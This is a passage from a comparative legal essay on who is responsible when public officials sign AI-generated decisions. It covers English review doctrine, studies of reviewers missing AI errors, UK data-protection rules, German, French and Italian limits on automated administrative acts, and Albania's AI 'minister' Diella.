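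Since the appeal was only about costs, these remarks are mostly guidance and not a binding rule, and Sohlberg called his insights preliminary. He said that Israeli law does not yet require agencies to disclose their use of AI, and that it may make sense to create such a duty. *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI*, a law firm's summary on law.co.il, therefore overstates his remarks when it lists transparency among the "new duties imposed".

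### What an official has to find out before signing

English law also distinguishes between taking advice and giving up a decision. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) cites a case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. In his view, an agency may lawfully use AI for a discretionary decision if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. If an official takes an active part rather than merely signing the output, the agency's power to use AI may be in little doubt. If nobody takes part in individual cases, the agency must first establish that it has this power, and it cannot assume that the *Carltona* principle, which lets officials act for ministers, also covers machines.

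Written reasons used to be some evidence that an official had considered the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) notes that generative AI may now reliably produce reasons for a recommended decision, which could be very convenient for overworked officials. Ramat Gan's letter of May 2025 gave more reasons than its 2023 refusal, though probably less thought went into it. Kanfi-Steinitz pointed out that without the details in the letter, the father might never have discovered what was wrong.

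An official can also make up her own mind without knowing enough. The leading English case on this is *Tameside*, reported in 1977. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq 2026) applies it to AI. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The Education Secretary doubted that it could select them in time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He judged the council's plan unreasonable and used a statutory power to order it to return to the original scheme.

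In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and an imperfect selection process alone would not show that. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, and he lost. He had not rubber-stamped the decision, so an official can avoid that fault and still fail the duty to inquire.

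Courts enforce this duty quite gently. According to Huq, the High Court held in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014) that it is mainly up to the public body to decide what to look into and how far. A claimant does not win by showing that another inquiry would have been sensible. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have believed that it knew enough, so the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. This standard of rationality is called the *Wednesbury* test, after a case from the 1940s. In 2019 the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for it to have the relevant information.

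Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty covers the system as well as the facts of the case. The authority should find out whether the system suits this kind of decision and how reliable it is. The more heavily the authority relies on the output, the further it should inquire. Sales had earlier suggested, more narrowly, that the duty could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias.

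A system can be reliable overall but unsuitable for some cases. Suppose a council tests a system on 10,000 requests for school transport and finds that it gets 97% right. Of those requests, 200 come from separated parents, and the system gets half of them wrong, along with 2% of the other 9,800. That makes 296 mistakes, so the 97% is correct, but an official who knows only that figure does not know enough to rely on the system for a separated parent's request. She can't be expected to run these tests herself, so the council has to run them and tell her the results.

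The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* test is demanding enough. Huq reports that Craig argues in his textbook *Administrative Law* for a stricter duty to inquire where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts look more closely where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test can already do this, because the information an authority needs depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, facts about the system's reliability may become central.

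The disagreement would hardly matter in a case like Ramat Gan's. One email to the ministry would have exposed the circular the letter relied on, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable authority signing the letter without looking the circular up. The disagreement would matter for the council with the 97% figure. The council could plausibly say that a good overall result satisfied it, and under *Wednesbury* a judge who would have wanted a breakdown might still have to let the decision stand. Under Craig's approach, the judge could ask whether the testing was good enough. Craig's approach is probably better where the decision is as serious as a disabled child's schooling, since the council chooses the tests and keeps the results. However, it would require judges to settle technical disputes for which they have little training.

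### Do reviewers catch the errors?

An official may understand an AI system well, have full power to overrule it, and still not notice when it is wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The 5 was always wrong: the student had either four of the five answers right and deserved an 8, or only one right and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark without much expertise.

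When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from AI. In the researchers' regression, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The label mattered less than the teachers' failure to fully correct the mark. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points off, and even when the mark carried a colleague's name, teachers left nearly half of that error uncorrected on average. However, the teachers had little at stake. Their reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student's mark depended on their answers.

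This is worrying for public agencies because refusals and penalties resemble harsh marks. Appeals may catch some of the errors that reviewers let through, because people have a reason to complain about errors that hurt them. But they must first be able to tell that something is wrong, and Ben Cohen's father needed a lawyer to do so.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied a task closer to the work of a benefits office. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food assistance, and gave each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, which let them vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

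| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The suggestions helped overall, but on easy questions a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. If 75% would have answered correctly on their own, only about 25% would do so after seeing it. Caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group and the 100% they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

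The earlier example assumed that food-safety reviewers would catch most of the software's mistakes and seldom cancel a sound order. These caseworkers' results suggest that assumption was rather optimistic, though the comparison is loose. The caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, the researchers asked them not to look anything up, and 37% failed an attention check. Officials might do better if they could consult the file and the rules, or worse if they had 200 files to clear by Friday.

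An agency could test its own officials by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch, provided it stopped any resulting letters from going out. If the officials caught almost none, their signatures would add very little to the system's output.

### Fewer safeguards when a person takes part

British data protection law makes some of a person's rights depend on how much the official did. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the country had inherited from the EU, with a new set of articles. Article 22C has been in force since 5 February 2026. It applies to a decision that uses personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and is "based solely on automated processing". An organisation that makes such decisions must have safeguards that do four things:

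- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. So if an official is meaningfully involved, Article 22C requires none of the four safeguards, however strongly the AI influenced the result. The safeguards seem meant to make up for the absence of a person, which explains the right to human intervention better than it explains the other three. Someone in the father's position would want to know that AI had shaped the refusal, and to reply to it and contest it, even if an official had read every word. He could still seek judicial review and use any appeal that another law gave him.

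The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, does not accept token human involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether someone can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

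EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that the ICO's draft guidance leaves a massive loophole, because a human could press a button while the machine makes all the meaningful decisions. This seems to misread the law, since pressing a button is not meaningful involvement and the safeguards would still apply. But EPIC has a point in practice, because the organisation first assesses its own reviewers and saves itself work if it finds their involvement meaningful. The person affected can't see what the reviewers did. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

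The stakes are higher when a decision uses sensitive data, such as details of a child's disability, because Article 22B prohibits solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or certain legal conditions apply. A council that could not lawfully let software alone refuse a disabled child's transport might therefore add a reviewer to make the process lawful, and would have a strong incentive to overstate the reviewer's role.

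Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a described kind of case does or does not involve a human meaningfully. For the intelligence services, the same Act already uses a much weaker test, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity. If ministers moved the general test in that direction, many more people could lose the four safeguards even though no reviewer had looked at their case. Parliament could avoid much of the difficulty by giving everyone the rights to information and to contest a significant decision whenever AI materially influenced it.

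### What a court can find out

Suppose an English father suspects that nobody read the refusal before signing it. If he has no right of appeal, he will have to prove this in judicial review. Sales explains that judges there examine the public body's powers and procedure, whether it considered the right things, and whether its decision was within the range of reasonable responses, but do not usually ask whether the decision was correct. They can also ask whether an official improperly delegated the decision, or applied a policy so rigidly that she would not consider an unusual case.

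All of this is relevant to an AI-written refusal, but judicial review suits disputes about law better than disputes about what happened in an office. Judges mostly work from written evidence. They seldom hear witnesses or order an agency to hand over documents, and they admit expert evidence only when they need it. Instead they rely on the agency's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully, even if they damage its case. A claimant who wants documents to challenge the agency's account generally needs some material suggesting that the account may be inaccurate.

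If the official says that she read the recommendation and agreed with it, the father will rarely have evidence to contradict her. Ramat Gan's invented circular was unusually helpful because it showed that nobody had checked. A better system would cite real rules, and a letter nobody had read would then look the same as one an official had considered for an hour.

Sales proposes several changes for automated decisions. The duty of candour should apply before a claim begins, because claimants need to know how a system works to show they have a case. Judges should be more willing to extend the three-month time limit, and may have to let experts give evidence and face cross-examination. If there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the agency to explain how the system works, since the agency has that information.

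When officials sign what an AI system wrote, their agency's records may show how long they spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. An official who approved 400 in an eight-hour day spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each. If she also never disagreed with the system, that would not prove she wasn't thinking, because the system might have been right every time, but it would be fair to make the agency explain her record.

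Judges find it harder to deal with a whole system than with one letter. Sales notes that there is no formal procedure for examining together all the claims that arise from the same algorithm. The Supreme Court also decided in *A* (2021) that a policy is not unlawful merely because it creates a risk of unfairness. The test is whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A policy telling officials to consider every AI recommendation carefully would pass that test easily, even if no official followed it. The father might get his own refusal cancelled, but other parents who had received similar letters would probably have to bring their own claims, and some might never find out that they had one.

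## French, German and Italian limits on automated administrative decisions

France, Germany and Italy limit in advance which machine outputs a public authority may issue as its own decisions. This leaves less to settle afterwards than in England, where a court has to work out whether an official took a real part in a decision.

Suppose a public research fund receives 2,000 applications from individual scientists and can afford 300 grants. A language model scores each application out of 100 for originality, feasibility and public benefit, using the fund's published criteria. The fund's computer then sends grants to the top 300 and refusals to everyone else. A biologist scores 71 when the cut-off is 74, and no official has read her application. The refusal settles her legal position until somebody overturns it, just as an order would, even though it doesn't require her to do anything.

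### The shared European rule

France, Germany and Italy all apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal probably has such an effect, since it rejects the biologist's claim to public money and may end her project.

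Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about her health. The article also applies to companies, and Uber drivers have relied on it. Britain has replaced Article 22 with rules that include Article 22C.

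Countries that share Article 22 can still have very different rules, because national law can authorise fully automated decisions. The article protects only human beings, so a small company that applied to the fund could not rely on it.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for the fund to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign the model's list. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the model's mark could be the decision in the biologist's case, even if an official signed the letter.

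Article 22 of the GDPR restricts what the fund may do to her, but does not determine whose act the refusal is. German lawyers had answered that question long before the regulation was adopted, because they had to explain why drivers must obey traffic lights.

### Traffic lights that give orders

A German authority usually binds people through an administrative act, a measure that settles an individual case under public law and has direct legal effect outside the administration. Building permits, tax assessments and refusals of grants are all administrative acts. An authority can address one act to a whole group, such as everyone who uses a certain road. German courts therefore treat a traffic sign as an administrative act directed at each driver who comes to it. On the same view, a red light is an order to stop, like a police officer's raised hand, and it comes from the authority that installed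 the light.

German lawyers treat a traffic light's signal as a directive in itself, not just an event that triggers a duty under the rules of the road. The authority's decisions about where to put the light and how to program it are enough to make each signal the authority's own.

A public authority can be liable for a traffic light's signal even when the light malfunctions. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a collision at a junction where the lights had shown green in both directions at once. It treated the false green as an unlawful measure by the authority, which had to pay compensation under the law of North Rhine-Westphalia whether or not anyone had been careless. Nobody had intended the signal, but the authority could not disown it, whereas the Australian tax office was able to disown its letter to Pintarich.

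A traffic light is an easy case, though, because its engineers can list every signal it will give and when. The doctrine shows that an authority can issue an act without considering the individual, but not that it can do so when the case calls for judgement.

### No discretion for the machine

Germany legislated for automated administrative decisions in stages. Ludwigs and Velling recount that earlier provisions relaxed the duties to hear people, follow a set form and give reasons when authorities used automatic equipment. Since 1 January 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue administrative acts with no human involvement. The section, as reproduced in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, requires that a legal provision permit the automation and that there be neither discretion nor an evaluative margin.

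Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal requirements are met. An evaluative margin is room to judge whether they are met, and courts review that judgment only within limits. An examiner has such a margin when marking an essay. If a statute provides that a fund "may support outstanding projects", the word "outstanding" gives the fund an evaluative margin and "may" gives it discretion.

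Broadcasting fees are an example of what the section allows. German households pay a flat fee for public broadcasting, and Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices automatically. It repeats the exclusion of decisions involving discretion or evaluative margins, so a computer may issue the notice but may not decide whether an unusual case deserves leniency.

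Even a simple rule can produce a wrong decision if the computer has no field for an important fact. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, would therefore require authorities to consider relevant facts that people report but the automated procedure would miss. For example, someone would have to read a man's letter saying that the flat on his fee notice had burned down.

The grant model clearly fails under section 35a, because marking originality means evaluating it. The model would be unlawful even if it agreed with a panel of professors in 99% of cases. A much cruder system could be lawful if, for example, a statute entitled every applicant with a doctorate and three recent papers to €5,000 and permitted a computer to issue the decisions. But the fund would then no longer be choosing the best projects.

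Section 35a is an ordinary statute, so a legislature can make exceptions to it. The German Fiscal Code already lets tax offices automate assessments unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A legislature could also pass a special law for grants, but that law would need to include the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

If the fund used the model without such a law, the biologist could not simply ignore the refusal. Under German law, an unlawful administrative act normally remains effective until the authority or a court sets it aside. It is void only if the error is especially serious and obvious, and lawyers could disagree about whether this error qualifies. She would usually have a month to challenge the refusal. The refusal may therefore be the fund's decision even though the fund had no power to make it this way.

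### Rules the agency can explain

French law does not bar public bodies from fully automating decisions that require an assessment of someone's situation. In 2018 the French parliament widened the exceptions to the ban on fully automated decisions to cover individual decisions by public bodies. A group of senators objected that officials would be giving up their power to assess individual cases. They were particularly concerned about algorithms that learn and revise their own rules, because an agency using one would not know the rule behind its decision and could not have published it beforehand.

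Conseil constitutionnel (2018), the decision of France's constitutional court numbered 2018-765 DC, upheld the provision. It reasoned that the agency defines the rules and criteria in advance and the algorithm only applies them to a person's situation, so nobody hands the power to make rules to a machine. An agency may rely on an algorithm alone only under three conditions:

- The decision must state that the agency used an algorithm, and the agency must explain its main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
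- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand details of how the algorithm works.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The court added that the agency must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how it was applied to her. It concluded that the agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's "control and validation".

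These conditions amount to a theory of attribution, though the court presented them only as conditions for a lawful decision. They determine when an agency can honestly call a result an application of its own rules. Suppose the fund approves a formula in March that gives originality 30% of the marks. The system keeps learning, and by June originality counts for 10%. The fund adopted the March formula, so a refusal in June applies a rule that no public body has made. An official could fix this by examining and approving the new formula before the fund used it.

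An agency's explanation lets others find out whether it has that control. If the fund can't explain how the biologist scored 71, it can't show that its published criteria produced the mark. The need for an explanation also bears on a question British tax law left open, whether "a score above 70" is a criterion that officials have decided. Under the French decision, an agency would have to explain the score as well as the cut-off.

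The grant model might escape the ban on self-revising algorithms, since a language model's parameters do not usually change during use. The fund could test one version and keep it for the whole round. If the supplier replaced that version overnight and the marks changed, the fund would be relying on a version it had not validated.

Explaining the mark is a bigger problem. The model can write a fluent explanation of why the application deserved 71, but it may not describe what determined the mark. The fund could check by changing only the name of the biologist's university and running the application again. If the mark rose to 78, an explanation that mentioned only her budget and methods was misleading. Such tests can expose a bad explanation but can't easily supply a complete one, so a French court would probably not accept the model as the sole basis for the refusal.

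The fund could also fail to meet the other conditions. The supplier might refuse to reveal how the model works, or the biologist might mention that she published little in 2024 because she was having cancer treatment. That statement is health data, so the fund could not let the model alone decide her case. If the fund deleted the statement first, the model would assess a record with an unexplained gap.

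### Teachers sent to distant provinces

Italian judges developed their rules after an algorithm sent teachers to jobs they had not asked for. A 2015 law authorised the education ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts in several phases, and software matched them to posts. Some upper-secondary teachers were offered jobs in lower-secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in provinces far from home. Weeks later, in the next phase, lower-ranked colleagues got posts near home. The teachers complained that the decisions gave no reasons and that no official had looked at their individual cases.

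They won in April 2019 before Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), in *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). The judges still thought agencies should generally be encouraged to automate the handling of large numbers of standard applications where the criteria are objective, partly because a computer rules out negligence or malice by the official handling the file.

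Italy's Council of State described the algorithm as a general administrative rule that people create and the machine only applies. Because software has no discretion to fill gaps, the rule must give a definite answer for every possible case, however improbable. Officials exercise their discretion earlier, when they design the rule. The rule must meet the same standards as any other, including reasonableness and proportionality, and a court must be able to review it fully.

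The algorithm must also be knowable, so the agency has to disclose who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The agency must also translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can read. The ministry could not explain how the software had allocated the posts, and the court held that this alone invalidated the procedure. The results also seemed to conflict with the 2015 law, which required the ministry to go through the provinces in each teacher's order of preference.

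In Marano's case, HMRC similarly could not show what any officer had done, but it succeeded because of section 103. The Italian ministry had no such provision. British officers only had to set the criteria, but the Italian judges also required the ministry to make its criteria intelligible to the teachers.

A second group of teachers had challenged their transfers in 2016. A lower court ruled for them because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an algorithm, without any administrative activity by officials. The Consiglio di Stato upheld the result in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), but on different grounds. It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, and thought that technical discretion in particular could benefit from them. This is hard to reconcile with the April judgment, which held that an agency cannot entrust discretion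 to software. The two may be compatible if officials use their discretion when they design the algorithm and again when they check its results.

The ministry argued that its algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its instructions. The judges replied that an agency must prove this and cannot assume that what the software does is lawful. They also refused to let suppliers keep the software confidential, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that such power requires.

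The December judgment requires that an algorithm be knowable, not be the sole basis for a decision, and not discriminate. Under the second requirement, somebody must be able to check the result and validate or reject it. The ban on discrimination applies even if the agency has met the other two requirements, so officials may need to correct the system's input data. The judges drew all three requirements from European law, but on human involvement they went further than Article 22, which lets national law authorise fully automated decisions. They also repeated the April judgment's praise for procedures that lead directly to a final decision, so it is unclear when a person has to step in.

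The result must also be attributable to the body that holds the legal power. The Consiglio di Stato held that this requires the body to be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful. An Australian deeming clause, by contrast, makes a program's output the Secretary's decision whether or not anyone in the department can check it.

The fund would struggle to meet these requirements with a language model. It could publish its marking criteria, but it could not turn the way the model applies them into a rule the biologist could read. It also could not be sure of a definite answer, because the same application might get 71 on one run and 75 on the next. The judges did not rule such systems out altogether, since the April judgment mentioned deep learning, the technique behind language models, and called for constant testing and updating.

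However, their description of an algorithm does not fit these systems well. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) quotes a 2021 judgment in which the Council of State distinguished a traditional algorithm, which applies preset rules, from AI, which keeps developing new criteria for drawing inferences from data. That dispute was about a contract for pacemakers, not about who had made an official decision. But if the distinction is right, people do not construct the rule that the grant model applies, at least not in the sense used in the April judgment.

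### One person, solely responsible

The Italian parliament adopted a simpler rule for AI in September 2025. Article 14 of law no. 132 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). The person in charge must keep the power to decide and "remains solely responsible" for any decision in which AI was used. The same law leaves medical decisions to doctors and reserves all decisions on the law, the facts and the evidence for judges.

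The fund therefore cannot let the model decide in Italy, however well it can explain the marks. The 2019 Italian judgments attributed the result to the competent body, and the 2025 law adds a person who answers for it. Section 103 of the British Finance Act moved responsibility the other way, from the officer to HMRC.

"Solely" probably means that nobody may blame the machine, though read literally it might seem to excuse the fund itself. Article 28 of the Italian constitution extends an official's civil liability to the state, and parliament is unlikely to have meant to change that with one word in an ordinary statute. The official may still carry more of the blame than she should. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 applications would take her about 17 working weeks. If the fund gave her two weeks, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. She would then be responsible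 for outputs that she had no real chance to check, as Sparrow and Flenady warn.

Article 14 does require public bodies to train their staff and organise their work so that they use AI responsibly. But they must do this with their existing budget and staff, which makes it less likely that the official will get her 17 weeks.

In July 2026 the Italian government sent parliament a 51-article draft decree with more detailed rules, the *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026). The decree covers the use of AI in public administration, among other fields, and would let national authorities inspect high-risk systems without notice.

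That decree would adapt Italian law to the EU's AI Act, which has its own oversight duties for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the bodies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers should understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to disregard its output.

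These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI for education, employment and law enforcement. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, gives the same start date. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start later. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the whole Act should be in effect in 2028.

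These duties under the Act may never apply to the grant model. Annex III covers systems that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits, which could include a student's living allowance but probably not a biologist's research grant. Even for systems it covers, the Act regulates who must oversee the output but leaves national law to settle whose decision it is.

### Where the rules diverge

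The fund could also use a simple formula that adds up points for facts on the application form, or have an official decide after seeing the model's mark. The three countries would treat these procedures differently.

| Procedure | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula adds up points and nobody reads the application | Lawful if a legal provision permits it and the rules leave nothing to judge | Lawful if the fund meets the three conditions and can explain the result | Probably lawful if the formula is knowable and officials can check the results |
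| A language model grades and nobody reads the application | Unlawful without a special statute | Probably unlawful, because the fund cannot explain the mark | Unlawful under the 2025 law |
| A language model recommends and an official decides | Lawful if the official uses her own judgement | Lawful if the official uses her own judgement | Lawful, and the official is responsible |

The answer about the formula in Italy depends on the 2025 law not covering that formula. The law applies to AI, and software that only follows fixed rules may not count as AI. If it does not, the 2019 judgments still govern it.

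If researchers found a way to explain exactly why a language model gave an application a score of 71, the French objection would largely disappear. The German and Italian objections would remain, because Germany's section 35a excludes evaluation by any machine and Italy's 2025 law reserves the decision for a person. The French approach is the most attractive if the worry is that nobody understands the output. But some people would object to a machine judging their work even if they understood how it did so, and under French law they could only appeal.

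The rules also differ in what the biologist would learn if an official made the decision. French law generally requires a public body to disclose that it used an algorithm, even when the decision was only partly based on it. In Italy, Article 14 requires public bodies to make the workings of their AI knowable and its use traceable. Germany's Section 35a covers only fully automated acts, so if an official at a German fund approved the model's list, the biologist might have no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

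However, if nobody claims that an official took part, the German rule is the easiest for her to enforce. She can tell from the words "may" and "outstanding" in the statute that a computer was not allowed to refuse her. In France she would need technical information about the model, and probably an expert to interpret it. In Italy, where an official's name would be on the refusal, she would have to find out what the official did in the two and a half minutes.

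## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, the same month Italy reserved official decisions for people, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella, Albanian for "sun". He put it in charge of public procurement, through which the state buys goods and services from private firms. According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025), he said Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

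Albania's president signed something much more modest than Rama had announced. An office's powers belong to whoever holds it, so if Diella had become a minister, its decisions might have bound people because of its post, without an official having to adopt them.

### What the decrees did

On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama as prime minister and making him responsible "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the English wording of an Associated Press report carried by the Manila Bulletin (2025). Begaj appointed the cabinet in a second decree on 15 September. The German broadcaster DW reports that the cabinet had 16 members and that Diella was not one of them.

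The Albanian Times article *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* instead described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry led by an AI minister. But when journalists asked President Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to Newsday (2025).

So the president appointed Rama and made him responsible for a system, but did not appoint the system itself to the cabinet.

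The Albanian constitution would have made a real appointment difficult. Article 103 lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, but only citizens can stand for parliament. Ministers also swear an oath and direct their departments on their own responsibility. DW concludes that every cabinet member must be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility.

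Diella addressed parliament on 18 September through an avatar of a woman in traditional dress. According to Fortune (2025), the speech included a complaint that people had called Diella unconstitutional and an argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes". The constitution does, however, refer to citizens. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella the floor because the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities. He seems to have let Diella use his own speaking time, which a minister would not have needed.

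### What Diella has done

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella, which began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for documents and services. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril describes Diella as an avatar powered by a large language model and says it is "not really part of the government".

Diella's face and voice come from the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to their use only for e-Albania. The government denies misusing them. *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that Bisha sued the cabinet and a state-owned company. She could hardly have sued Diella itself, because it has no money or legal existence of its own.

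There is little evidence of Diella's work in procurement. Albania's Constitutional Court describes it as a tool for processing data in tenders, a much narrower role than taking every decision. On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, which Diella introduced in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Rama said that everything would pass through Diella, according to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026). Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

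"Pass through" could describe very different roles for Diella. If it checks that bidders have attached the right certificates, officials still choose the winners. If it scores the bids and officials sign the results, the same problem arises as in Ramat Gan, where an official's signature was little evidence of who had done the reasoning.

### A minister in name only

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the main opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They said this also bypassed the constitution's safeguards for appointing ministers.

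The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. According to its announcement, in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), it considered three possible grounds for hearing the case. The court can review general rules, but the decrees affected only Rama. It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute. It can also examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no office-holder to examine.

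The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the virtual minister is an AI program with no legal capacity, no ability to act independently and no rights of its own. The rules on who may be a minister therefore do not apply to it. Diella is also not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own.

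The court let Rama's decrees stand because, in its view, they had not appointed a minister. The opposition lost the case, although the court accepted much of its argument. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

*Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) also summarizes a general principle stated by the court, that the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers", responsibilities or accountability. Any authority Diella's outputs have must therefore come from a body that already had the power to decide. But the court was not reviewing a tender, so a firm that suspects Diella of deciding one unlawfully would have to challenge that result separately.

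The majority's reasoning implies that the rules against ministers having conflicting jobs or business interests do not cover Diella, because it is not a minister. That is harmless if Diella only sorts data. If the government let it choose suppliers, it would have a minister's influence without the checks on a minister, and the dissenting judges would have a stronger case.

### Can anyone bribe it?

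The government argues for Diella on the grounds that software has no bank account, no relatives in the construction business and no career to protect. This is a serious argument in a country that ranked 80th out of 180 on Transparency International's corruption index. When Rama announced Diella, the mayor of the capital was in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts.

Suppose a town wants 2,000 school desks. One firm offers them at €80 each and another at €110. If the desks are equally good, the town should choose the first firm and save €60,000. A bribed panel might find a reason to choose the second, but a program that compares prices would choose the first.

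But an official who wants the expensive firm to win can act earlier, by requiring bidders to have supplied at least five Albanian schools in the past two years when he knows that only that firm has done so. The program will apply his condition as written and exclude the cheaper bid, so the town still pays €60,000 too much.

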